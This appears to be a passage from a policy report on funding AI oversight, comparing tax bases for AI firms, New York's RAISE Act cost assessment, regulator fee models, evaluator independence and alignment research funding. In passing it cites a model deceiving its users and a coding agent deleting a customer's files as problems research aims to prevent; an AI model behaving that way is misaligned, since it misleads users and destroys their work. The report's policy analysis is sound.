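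The test also favors the profit levy because the two firms started with so little profit that the government needed a high rate to raise $17 million. When $100 moves from B's wages to B's profit, the payroll levy loses 50 cents and the profit levy gains $2.13. In the US tax system, by contrast, corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labor, according to *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a RAND report by Price and Suresh (2026). In *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, Iselin and Nunn (2026) project that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion to federal revenue by 2030. They estimate that the gain would be about twice as large if labor and capital kept their 2026 shares of income.

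What B does with its saving matters even more than the rates. The table gives the yields, in millions of dollars, for five possibilities. Where B cuts its prices, customers are assumed to buy the same amount as before.

| Where B's $1.2bn saving goes | Payroll | Sales | Compute | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half to A, half to B's profit | 11.0 | 17.5 | 18.0 | 29.8 |
| Half to A, half to customers through lower prices | 11.0 | 17.0 | 18.0 | 17.0 |
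| 30% to A, the rest to B's profit | 11.0 | 17.3 | 17.6 | 34.9 |
| 3% to A, the rest to B's profit | 11.0 | 17.0 | 17.1 | 41.7 |
| 3% to A, the rest to customers | 11.0 | 16.0 | 17.1 | 17.0 |

The 3% and 30% come from *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026), which used spending records from the payments company Ramp. For every dollar firms cut from spending on freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr, they spent 3 to 30 cents more on OpenAI and Anthropic. The full cost of replacing the freelancers was probably higher, because the study leaves out other AI suppliers and any engineers the firms hired to run the systems. Replacing permanent staff may also cost more than replacing freelancers. Still, half of the saving looks like a high guess for A's share. If A gets much less, a levy on AI sales or compute will recover little of what a payroll levy loses.

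Competition could force B to pass its saving on to customers. Price and Suresh warn that if AI is widely available at close to the cost of running it, rivals could undercut existing firms until little profit is left to tax. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026) reaches a similar result with a computer model of a country that buys its AI from abroad. In the model, competition removes most ordinary profit and local firms deduct what they pay the foreign AI owner, so corporate tax raises almost nothing.

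The payroll figure assumes that nobody hires the people B lays off. ITIF thinks that displaced workers are unlikely to leave the labor market for good. If other employers in the country hired all of B's former workers at the same pay, the payroll levy would recover to $17.0 million. If rehiring them took six months, the levy would raise $14.0 million in the first year.

B might not cut its staff. PYMNTS's *AI Adoption Fuels Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows* describes a study of 21,559 US firms by Ramp and the workforce analytics firm Revelio Labs. Firms that spent heavily on AI increased their headcount by 10.2% in the two years after they adopted it. If B's payroll grew by that much, the payroll levy would raise $18.5 million. The study doesn't show that AI caused the hiring, since growing firms may be quicker to buy AI. It is still a good reason to treat the 40% cut as a stress test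 rather than a forecast.

### Case two: compute gets cheaper

Go back to the original figures, and suppose that the price of compute falls tenfold while both firms use five times as much. Their spending changes by

1/10 × 5 = 1/2

so it falls from $5.1 billion to $2.55 billion, and the levy on compute spending raises $8.5 million instead of $17 million. To keep the yield steady, use would have to rise tenfold.

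A levy per physical unit moves in the opposite direction. If a chip costs $3 an hour to rent, the two firms start with 1.7 billion chip-hours a year, and a levy of one cent per chip-hour raises the same $17 million. After the change, they use 8.5 billion chip-hours and owe $85 million. Because the rental price has fallen tenfold, the levy has risen from 0.33% of the price to 3.3%. A charge on tokens may face an even larger price fall, since Wossnig cites a critic of token taxes who puts the fall in token prices at roughly 200-fold a year.

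The effect of cheaper compute on the other levies depends on whether A cuts its prices. If A keeps its prices and sales the same, the $2.5 billion it saves on compute turns its loss into a $1.5 billion profit. The profit levy then raises $49.9 million, most of it from A. If A instead passes the whole saving on to customers, its sales fall to $7.5 billion and it still makes a loss. The sales levy drops to $14.9 million, and the profit levy raises only $18.1 million, slightly more than at the start because B also spends less on compute.

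Compute costs can change quickly relative to sales. Tully reports that Anthropic took in less than 70 cents in revenue for every dollar it spent on compute at the end of 2025, but $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026. A levy on compute spending that equaled 1% of Anthropic's sales at the end of 2025 would have equaled about 0.33% of sales six months later.

### Case three: B buys A

If B buys A after replacing its staff as in case one, A's $600 million of sales to B become internal to one group and no longer count. The sales levy then falls from $17.5 million to $17.0 million. If B were A's only customer, $10 billion of the $20 billion in total sales would be internal, and the levy would yield $8.5 million.

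The profit levy loses more. If it applies to the group's combined profit, A's $700 million loss cancels half of B's $1.4 billion profit, and the yield falls from $29.8 million to $14.9 million. Taxing the companies separately might not help, because A could charge B $700 million more, raising A's profit to zero and cutting B's to $700 million. Officials would then have to show that the price was artificial. The payroll and compute levies raise the same amount as before, because the group still employs the same people and uses the same chips.

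A sales levy can encourage such mergers. In *Vertical Integration and Production Inefficiency*, Hansen, Miller and Weber studied the cannabis industry in Washington State, which replaced a 25% tax on each firm's sales with a single tax at the shop. They found that a 1% fall in the share of the price that a supplier kept after tax increased integration by 0.15% in the short run and by more than twice as much in the long run. At the short-run rate, a 25% tax would increase integration by about 4%, but a levy of 0.085% would increase it by only about 0.01%. AI firms may respond differently from cannabis growers, but B is unlikely to buy a company to save about $500,000 a year.

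### Case four: A moves its computing abroad

Using the original figures again, suppose A moves all its computing to another country but keeps its engineers and customers where they are. A levy on computing done in the country would then apply only to B's $100 million of computing, so it would raise about $0.3 million. If A moved only four fifths of its computing, the levy would raise $3.7 million. The other three levies would still raise $17 million each, provided the sales levy is based on where customers are.

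Wossnig's model gives the same ranking. A 10% levy on AI revenue raises about 3.7% of the country's output whether all of the computing or only a fifth of it takes place there. Wossnig acknowledges that this follows from how the model defines the levy, so it is an illustration and not independent evidence. Unlike the two-firm example, the model also includes lost output. When the AI owner offers less AI as the levy rises, revenue keeps growing up to a rate of 40%, but output falls to about 78% of what it would otherwise be.

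A would have little reason to move its computing abroad at the starting rate. It would save $16.7 million in levy but pay an extra $50 million if computing cost just 1% more there. At a 5% levy, it would save $250 million, more than enough to cover that extra cost. Contracts can delay a move, though. Tully counts $630 billion of computing deals in Anthropic's prospectus, and 70% of that amount can't be canceled. A developer with similar commitments at home would probably put its next data center abroad rather than abandon its current one. Growiec and colleagues note that taxing capital this mobile would often require countries to cooperate.

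### The four cases side by side

The table shows each levy's yield in millions of dollars. Case one uses the original even split of B's saving, case two assumes A keeps its prices, and case three builds on case one with a levy on the group's combined profit.

| Levy | Start | One: B replaces staff | Two: cheaper compute | Three: B buys A | Four: computing abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | 17.0 | 11.0 | 17.0 | 11.0 | 17.0 |
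| Sales | 17.0 | 17.5 | 17.0 | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| Compute spending | 17.0 | 18.0 | 8.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Compute, per chip-hour | 17.0 | 18.0 | 85.0 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Profit | 17.0 | 29.8 | 49.9 | 14.9 | 17.0 |

The sales levy is the steadiest of the four, but it hardly grows when AI replaces workers. The profit levy can grow a great deal, depending on who keeps the gains.

### Running the test on real figures

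1. List the firms that the law would cover. Record each one's sales, payroll, compute spending and profit in the country, using the definitions in the draft law.
2. Add up each base, and divide the money needed by the total to get the rate.
3. Work out what each firm would pay under each levy.
4. Recalculate for staff cuts, cheaper compute, a merger, a move abroad and a bad year for sales. Change one thing at a time and keep the rates fixed.
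5. Compare each levy's lowest yield with the money needed. The law must cover the gap with a reserve or a higher rate. In case one, the payroll levy is $6 million short, and its rate would have to rise from 0.5% to 0.77%.
6. Repeat the calculation with different assumptions about savings and prices. If the ranking of the levies changes, look for evidence on that assumption before choosing a base.

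For staff cuts, call the saving in wages *S*. The employer pays a share *a* of it to AI firms, which spend a share *c* of what they receive on compute. The employer gives a share *p* to customers through lower prices and keeps the rest. The bases then change as follows:

payroll: −*S*

sales: (*a* − *p*) × *S*

compute: *a* × *c* × *S*

employer's profit: (1 − *a* − *p*) × *S*

AI firms' profit also rises by *a* × (1 − *c*) × *S*, but this adds to the yield only if the firms are already profitable. In case one, *S* is $1.2 billion, *a* and *c* are both 0.5, and *p* is zero.

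Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner take a similar approach to the federal budget in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026). They consider the size and timing of AI's effects too uncertain for a single forecast, so they examine several combinations of faster growth, greater inequality, job displacement and a higher capital share.

When profit margins are thin, a bad year reduces the revenue from a profit levy much more than the revenue from a sales levy. If B's sales fell by 4% and its costs stayed the same, its profit would halve. The profit levy would then raise $8.5 million, while the sales levy would still raise $16.7 million. The amount raised by a profit levy also depends on how profit is defined. At a rate of 2.125%, Anthropic would owe nothing on the operating loss that Nolan reported for the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz, citing Bloomberg, puts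 its adjusted operating profit for the same quarter at 11% of revenue, and the levy on that profit would be about $39 million.

Who bears a levy depends on pass-through, the share that firms recover from customers. Hansen, Miller and Weber (2017) found in *The Taxation of Recreational Marijuana* that consumers bore 44% of the burden of Washington's cannabis taxes. If that held for the two firms, customers would bear about $7.5 million of the $17 million sales levy. If the firms could pass on all of it, replacing a payroll levy with a sales levy would move the cost from workers to customers, and A's owners would pay nothing extra.

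## Charging AI developers for evaluation and oversight

A government can fund AI oversight the way many countries fund bank supervision. It decides how much the oversight agency needs and divides the bill among the companies the agency oversees (a pro rata assessment). New York will charge the largest AI developers this way from 1 January 2027. The sums are small for companies of this size. The harder problems are dividing the bill fairly and preventing the companies from influencing the agency they fund.

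### What the evaluators have to spend

The UK's AI Security Institute tests powerful models before their release and makes grants for alignment research. DSIT, the government department that runs it, planned a budget of £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million (about $80 million) for each year after that until 2029–30. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Spread evenly over the four years to 2029–30, that would raise the budget to £90 million a year. The institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 models, according to DSIT's annual report for 2025–26.

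The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is much smaller. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2026, about an eighth of the British budget, and it probably began that year with a few dozen staff at most. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by two members of Congress (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), would establish the center in law and require it to evaluate American and foreign AI systems.

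The European Union's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but only one of its five original units dealt with AI safety. The office set aside about €9 million for outside contractors to help it test models for dangerous abilities. The EU's general budget pays for the office, because the AI Act as adopted in 2024 did not create a supervisory fee.

Even the British budget of £60 million is small next to what developers spend. It would cover less than two days of Anthropic's computing, which cost about $49 million a day in the first half of 2026. At Anthropic's average personnel cost of $1.2 million a year, it would pay for fewer than 70 people, with nothing left for computing. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) note that governments struggle to compete with companies for AI talent, and they give funding for regulators as one of three main reasons to tax AI.

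METR, an independent nonprofit that tests how well AI models can work on their own, has relied mainly on donations. It has refused payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free computing power and access to their models. Other independent evaluators sell their services to developers.

An evaluator that refuses payment is still not fully independent, because it needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Taxpayers fund the British institute, but it too tests models under access agreements with the developers.

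### New York's assessment clause

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). DIGIT, a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, will oversee the law.

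The official text from the New York State Senate applies the assessment to "large frontier developers", which are companies that meet two tests:

- They have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or started to. Later fine-tuning of the model counts toward the total.
- Together with their affiliates, they had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The revenue test counts all revenue, not just revenue from AI or from New York. But the law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at New York universities. Companies that only use another developer's model, or build products on it, are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

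Section 1428 requires the department to charge these developers "in pro rata shares" for the cost of administering the law, including indirect costs. The law does not define the shares. The department could divide the cost by revenue, by the time its staff spend on each company, or equally, and the office can make rules to settle the question. Fingerlakes1.com's *New York plans November registration push for large AI developers* (2026) noted that the governor did not say how much companies would owe when she announced preparations for the law in September 2026.

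The department's fee for cryptocurrency firms suggests how it might charge AI developers. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the law behind it lets the department's head divide costs in whatever proportions she considers "just and reasonable". Each firm's bill has one part for regulation and another for supervision, and the department sorts firms into tiers by how much oversight time it expects them to need. Firms get four quarterly bills, each for about a quarter of the estimated cost, and a fifth at the end of the year to correct the estimate (Arnold & Porter, 2023).

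Suppose an AI developer's share is 20% and the department expects to spend $20 million. The developer pays $1 million each quarter. If the department actually spends $22 million, the developer gets a fifth bill for $400,000, its share of the extra $2 million.

The crypto fee can cover only costs that are "solely attributable" to regulating crypto firms. The RAISE Act also covers indirect costs, so developers may dispute how much of the department's rent and legal staff they should pay for. The Act sets no maximum, but the department can't charge more than it spends.

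For now, the money will mostly pay people to read reports. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) found that neither law requires any specific test of a model. New York's AI oversight office announced its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), so its early budgets may be well below $20 million. If New York wants the office to run its own tests on the scale of the British institute, the legislature should add that purpose to the law. A budget of $80 million would equal about 0.06% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's latest annualized revenues.

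California's law has similar safety rules but no assessment, so the state's taxpayers pay to enforce it.

The penalties for not paying look weak. A company that fails to register owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. If a company doesn't pay its assessment, the office can levy an amount equal to the debt, which Davis Wright Tremaine read as only recovering what is owed. The stronger threat is that a large developer is barred from operating a frontier model in New York without registering and paying its share. Registration had opened by mid-November 2026, when the state's attorney general created a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

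Federal action could end the assessment. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the RAISE Act a likely target of the Trump administration's efforts to stop states from regulating AI, and Obernolte and Trahan's draft has a section on replacing state laws about AI development. If Congress overrode New York's law, it would need another way to pay for the work. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass tax bills with a simple majority in the Senate, where most other bills need 60 votes. Congress might be able to pass the charge this way, but the process generally excludes rules with little effect on the budget, so the safety requirements would probably need a separate bill.

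### Dividing a $20 million bill

If New York divides the cost by revenue, each developer owes

bill = agency's budget × (developer's revenue ÷ all covered developers' revenue)

The table shows a $20 million budget divided among five firms. In the last column, the largest firm has left, perhaps because it closed or stopped offering its models in New York.

| Firm | Share of revenue | Bill | Bill after A leaves |
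|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $8.0m | none |
| B | 20% | $4.0m | $6.7m |
| C | 20% | $4.0m | $6.7m |
| D | 10% | $2.0m | $3.3m |
| E | 10% | $2.0m | $3.3m |

B's bill rises by two thirds although its own sales have not changed. It now has a third of the remaining revenue, so it owes a third of the $20 million. Phone companies face the same problem when the Universal Service Fund's base shrinks.

The office would have less to do without A, so its budget should fall too, though probably by less than 40%. The law could also limit how fast a bill can rise. With a limit of 25% a year, B and C would each pay $5 million and D and E $2.5 million each, a total of $15 million. A reserve would have to cover the other $5 million until the bills rose enough or the office cut its spending.

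This method handles growth better than a fixed-rate levy. If A's revenue doubles while the other developers' revenue stays the same, A's bill rises to $11.4 million and theirs fall, but the office still receives $20 million.

How much each developer pays would depend heavily on how New York defines revenue. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising, and OpenAI had $13 billion. If New York used total revenue, Google would pay about 30 times as much as OpenAI. Using only AI revenue would require rules for AI that is bundled with other products or used internally, as would any levy on AI sales.

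The choice of year also affects each company's share, because these companies grow so fast. Anthropic's figures imply 2025 revenue of between $4 billion and $5 billion. If Anthropic and OpenAI split a bill in proportion to 2025 revenue, OpenAI would pay about three quarters of it. If they split it by their latest annualized revenues, Anthropic would pay about 62%. Using revenue from the latest four quarters would keep the shares closer to the companies' current size.

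Equal shares would avoid these disputes but would be hard on a company that had just passed the $500 million threshold. If such a company split a $20 million bill equally with Anthropic and OpenAI, it would owe $6.7 million, or 1.3% of its revenue. Dividing the bill by revenue would reduce its share to about $76,000.

### How other regulators divide their costs

**Fees based on users, capped by profit.** Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission charges online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU for the cost of supervising them. It divides the cost mainly by number of users, but no company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income. A company that makes a loss therefore pays nothing, however many users it has, and profitable companies cover its share. Amazon and several other companies paid nothing toward the first year's bill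 of about €45 million, while Meta paid about €11 million.

Meta and TikTok challenged their fees, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decisions charging them. The court found that the Commission should have set out its method for counting users in a formal regulation rather than in those decisions. It kept the fees in force for up to 12 months so the Commission could correct the mistake. New York could reduce the risk of a similar challenge by adopting its share formula as a regulation before it sends the first bill.

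**Market value.** The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit US companies' accounts, had a budget of about $400 million in 2025. Most of the money comes from companies listed on US stock markets, which pay in proportion to their average market value over the year. The audit firms pay little of the cost.

Under this rule, a loss-making AI company that investors expect to become very profitable, such as Anthropic, would have to pay. The average also smooths out swings in the share price. But OpenAI has no daily share price, so officials would have to use the valuation from its latest funding round. Google's market value, like its revenue, comes largely from other businesses.

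In fiscal 2026, drug companies paid the US Food and Drug Administration about $4.7 million to review each new drug application that included clinical data. About four fifths of the review program's fee income comes from annual charges on approved drugs, because the number of applications changes from year to year. Income from a fee for each AI model tested would vary in the same way. The fee would also encourage developers to describe new models as minor updates.

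**Hourly and flat annual fees.** The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. It charges a little over $300 an hour for work on a particular plant and an annual fee of roughly $5 million per reactor for its general costs. When reactors close, the remaining ones share the general costs, so in 2019 Congress limited increases in the annual fee. An AI evaluator could charge by the hour for investigating a specific incident, but hourly fees for routine testing would give developers a reason to keep the tests short.

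The next table shows some of these rules applied to the same five firms, assuming that A and C make losses and B belongs to a large, profitable technology group. Investors value the firms at 35%, 50%, 10%, 3% and 2% of their combined total.

| Share rule | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $8.0m | $4.0m | $4.0m | $2.0m | $2.0m |
| Equal shares | $4.0m | $4.0m | $4.0m | $4.0m | $4.0m |
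| Revenue, with an EU-style profit cap | nothing | $10.0m | nothing | $5.0m | $5.0m |
| Market value | $7.0m | $10.0m | $2.0m | $0.6m | $0.4m |

The profit cap is the worst of these rules for AI, because the leading developer pays nothing and the two smallest pay more than twice as much as they would without it. It might also fail to raise the full $20 million. With the cap at 0.05% of profit, B would need a profit of at least $20 billion to owe its $10 million, and D and E would need $10 billion each. Dividing the bill among developers according to their AI revenue over the latest four quarters, with a limit on yearly increases, would suit New York best.

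### Whether paying buys influence

People worry that an agency will go easy on the companies that fund it. Drug review offers the most evidence, although it is mixed.

Since 1992, US drug companies have paid fees that now cover around two thirds of the cost of the FDA's work on human drugs. A company pays the application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, so the fee doesn't buy an approval. Companies have influence because the fees expire every five years, and before Congress renews them, the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry, including deadlines for reviewing applications.

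The fees paid for more FDA reviewers, and typical drug review times fell from about two years to less than one. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than drugs approved at other times to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data and the conclusion. In the same year, Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster approvals had saved many more years of life than were lost to any additional unsafe drugs.

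Deadlines could distort decisions even if taxpayers funded the FDA. Industry payments matter because they give companies a say in setting those deadlines. An AI law can avoid this by making the assessment permanent and leaving developers out of any negotiation over how long tests take. The legislature should still review the definitions regularly, but funding should continue during the review.

A more direct risk is that a regulator funded by a few large firms will be reluctant to act against them. Washington Mutual, a US savings bank that failed in 2008, provided 12% to 15% of the income of its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision. Senate investigators later found that the office's examiners had identified serious problems at the bank for years, but that the office's leaders had done little about them. Banks could also switch to another regulator and take their fees with them. Congress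 abolished the office in 2010.

In the five-firm example, A pays 40% of the budget, far more than Washington Mutual's share. But if A left, a pro rata assessment would require the other firms to cover its share, so the regulator would not lose that money. A also can't choose a different regulator without leaving New York, though it can lobby Congress to override the state's law.

Funding oversight through gifts from developers carries more risk than funding it through compulsory charges. OpenAI and Anthropic will offer up to £200 million of model credits to a new British biosecurity program, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). Credits cost a developer less than their list price, can usually be spent only on its own models, and may not be renewed. The same amount in cash from a compulsory charge would let the program choose its own suppliers.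 The program is separate from the AI Security Institute, but the same government runs both.

### Who chooses the evaluator

The risk is greater when a company both chooses and pays its inspector, because an inspector who reports bad news may lose the next contract.

Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Some of the 473 factories in the experiment continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accurate reports.

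Under the usual system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was well above it. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory had met the limit. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution. The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment, the central fund and the repeated measurements each contributed to the improvement.

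This design would need some changes for AI evaluation. A second team can recheck a factory's chimney emissions in a day, but it can recheck an AI evaluation only if the developer gives it the same access as the first team. Few organizations have the necessary skills, so a random draw might pick one that can't do the work or that also works for a competitor. A public body could instead draw from a short list of qualified evaluators without conflicts, and keep the same evaluator for perhaps three years to give it time to learn how the developer works.

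Companies that choose their own inspectors may resist losing that choice. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to many of the investments they rated, because banks had been choosing and paying the agencies. The final law required only a study and left further action to regulators, who have not created such a board.

### Outside auditors and evaluators inside the companies

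Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may choose auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors must check. This makes it easier to pick lenient ones.

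A shared fund would fix part of this. Suppose each of the six audits costs $5 million, and a public body spends another $3 million for a second team to recheck some of the work. The total is $33 million, or $5.5 million for each company. All six companies are so large that equal shares would be fair enough, so nobody would have to separate Nvidia's AI revenue from the rest of its sales. The public body would hold the money, assign the auditors and pay them the same amount whatever they found.

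Under Obernolte and Trahan's draft bill, licensed "independent verification organizations" would audit developers, and CAISI would analyze their reports. Licensing can keep out unqualified auditors, but if developers could choose among the licensed ones, those with a reputation for leniency might get more work.

Evaluators working inside the companies can see much more than an auditor who visits once a year. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's and compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

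In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The comparison with bank examiners is only partly right, because examiners work for a government agency and the bank can't end their access or edit their findings. Anthropic and OpenAI set up their arrangements voluntarily and could presumably end them. Financial ties can also create conflicts of interest. For example, Goodfire is a private company whose investors include Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor.

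A pro rata assessment could pay the evaluators' salaries and computing costs, so they would not depend on donors or the developer. It would not guarantee them access, which the law would have to require separately. Under the RAISE Act, a developer that removes sensitive information from its published safety documents must, where possible, describe what it removed and why, and must keep the full version for five years. A legislature could apply the same rule to outside evaluators' reports and have the full version sent to the regulator.

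The law should also make it harder for an AI developer to quietly drop an evaluator that criticizes it. When a US public company changes its financial auditor, it must announce the change within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements over its accounts. The former auditor must then state whether it agrees with what the company disclosed. The law could require the same of an AI developer that ends an evaluator's access.

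## Paying for alignment research

Alignment research looks for ways to prevent the problems that evaluators can find, such as a model deceiving its users. It costs more than evaluation and has no obvious customer. Developers, philanthropists and governments already pay for some of it, and philanthropic funding is growing fast. A levy should therefore concentrate on research that helps the whole industry and the public but does little for any one company's product.

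### Who pays now

Companies normally report a single total for research and development, so outsiders can only estimate what developers spend on alignment. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. If that means 250 to 400 people, and each costs as much as Anthropic's average employee ($1.2 million a year), they cost $300 million to $480 million a year, excluding computing. Some of them work on kinds of safety other than alignment. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) looks at companies' publications instead, but that method favors firms that publish their safety work and keep product research secret.

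Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, reports larger commitments than any other outside funder. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and the training of new researchers, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The 2025 amount would pay for about a week of Anthropic's computing. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

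These are promises, many covering several years. The 2026 total includes $160 million for Resolution, a new nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. Resolution will get $52 million of that only if it hires enough people and needs the computing power.

Future gifts depend heavily on the value of AI companies. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Only Anthropic has listed so far, and the estimate covers giving to every cause, not just AI safety.

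The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is much richer but has given far less to alignment. It held about $167 billion at the end of 2025, nearly all in OpenAI shares and rights to shares, and awarded about $41 million in grants that year, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It has since approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

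Much of that money goes to other causes. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific data, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) lists $50 million for local nonprofits. *Resilience in the age of AI* (Zaremba) reports that the foundation was also finalizing more than $130 million in "AI resilience" grants. These cover biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI's effects on young people and the safety of AI models, and only the last includes alignment. The foundation has promised a combined $25 billion for resilience and disease research but has not given a date.

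The main government program devoted to alignment is the Alignment Project, which the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched in July 2025. It raised £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Several other companies, foundations and governments contributed. The institute planned to open another round in the summer of 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar program that year as unlikely. Some of the institute's extra £120 million may also go to alignment, but the share is unknown because EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) lists testing, research and technical standards together.

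| Funder | Amount | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own teams | $300m–$480m a year | Rough estimate | All safety staff, without computing |
| Coefficient Giving | $351m in 2025, over $1bn expected in 2026 | Committed, partly over several years | Technical safety, security and training researchers |
| OpenAI Foundation | Over $130m | Being finalized during 2026 | Model safety and three other subjects |
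| Alignment Project | £27m (about $36m) | Awarded | Alignment research only |

The rows overlap slightly because developers helped pay for the Alignment Project, and a total would mix annual costs with multi-year pledges.

### What a developer would fund anyway

Developers have good commercial reasons to pay for some alignment research. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Irving helped establish the method at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Resolution calls it today's primary alignment technique. It also makes chatbots more useful, so every developer would pay for it now. They would also pay for work that stops a coding agent from deleting a customer's files.

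Other research is closer to a public good. A mathematical theory of when training produces safe behavior would help every developer, including those that paid nothing for it. A company has even less reason to look for evidence that its own approach to alignment will fail. Resolution chose to stay independent partly because such evidence would be easier to publicize from outside an AI company.

Resolution also argues that safety research inside AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them experimental rather than theoretical. Resolution was raising money for an alternative when it wrote this, but OpenAI accepts part of the argument. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes developers as well placed to do research that needs their best models and a lot of computing power, and outsiders as essential for theoretical work that may not fit any company's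 plans.

The public share of the benefit determines how much a levy should pay. Suppose a project costs $10 million and would be worth $4 million to the developer that carries it out and $20 million to everyone else. The developer won't pay for it alone, but a grant of a little over $6 million would make it profitable. A grant of $10 million would waste almost $4 million. If the project were worth $12 million to the developer, the developer would need no grant.

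Officials can't observe these values, so the law needs simple rules. The levy could pay nothing for work on a developer's own product, half the cost of methods the developer publishes for others to use, and the full cost of independent theory and attempts to repeat published results. It could also pay for a secure shared laboratory. Resolution predicts that developers will withhold their strongest models from outsiders who lack good security. It would be expensive for each small research group to build that security separately.

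### How farmers and power companies share research costs

Australian farmers pay levies to 15 research and development corporations, each covering an industry such as grain, wool or fishing. Most grain growers pay 0.99% of the value of what they sell, and the buyer usually deducts it from the payment. The government matches each corporation's research spending, up to 0.5% of the value of the industry's output. A grower who sells A$1 million of wheat pays A$9,900, and the government adds up to A$5,000.

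The match gives farmers a reason to support a levy. If each dollar of research raises their income by 60 cents, they would lose money by paying for it alone. With a full match, each dollar they pay buys two dollars of research and brings them $1.20. The rest of the benefit goes to consumers and other industries, which is why taxpayers contribute.

Farmers also influence the levy rate. Wool growers vote on theirs, and in 2018 they cut it from 2% to 1.5%. Farmers who pay the levy can elect directors of some industry-owned corporations, while the grain corporation's directors are chosen for their skills.

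The corporations have reported a return of about A$10.50 over 25 years for each dollar spent. But a high return doesn't prove that the public match was necessary. In 2011 the Productivity Commission, an independent government adviser, concluded that part of the match paid for research that farmers had good reason to fund on their own. It recommended halving the 0.5% limit over ten years, but the government kept the limit unchanged.

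The United States has similar levies on farm products, known as checkoffs. Cattle producers pay $1 for each animal they sell, which has lost about two thirds of its value since the 1980s. Soybean growers pay 0.5% of the sale price. Producers nominate the members of each program's board, and the Secretary of Agriculture appoints them. The boards fund advertising as well as research, and the beef program spends far more on advertising.

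The board that spends the beef levy commissioned a study from a Cornell economist, who estimated that the levy returned $11.91 to producers for every dollar spent from 2014 to 2018. The estimate relies on a statistical model to separate the effect of advertising from everything else that changes demand. Some of the gain may come from people buying beef instead of pork, which helps cattle producers but adds much less to the economy as a whole.

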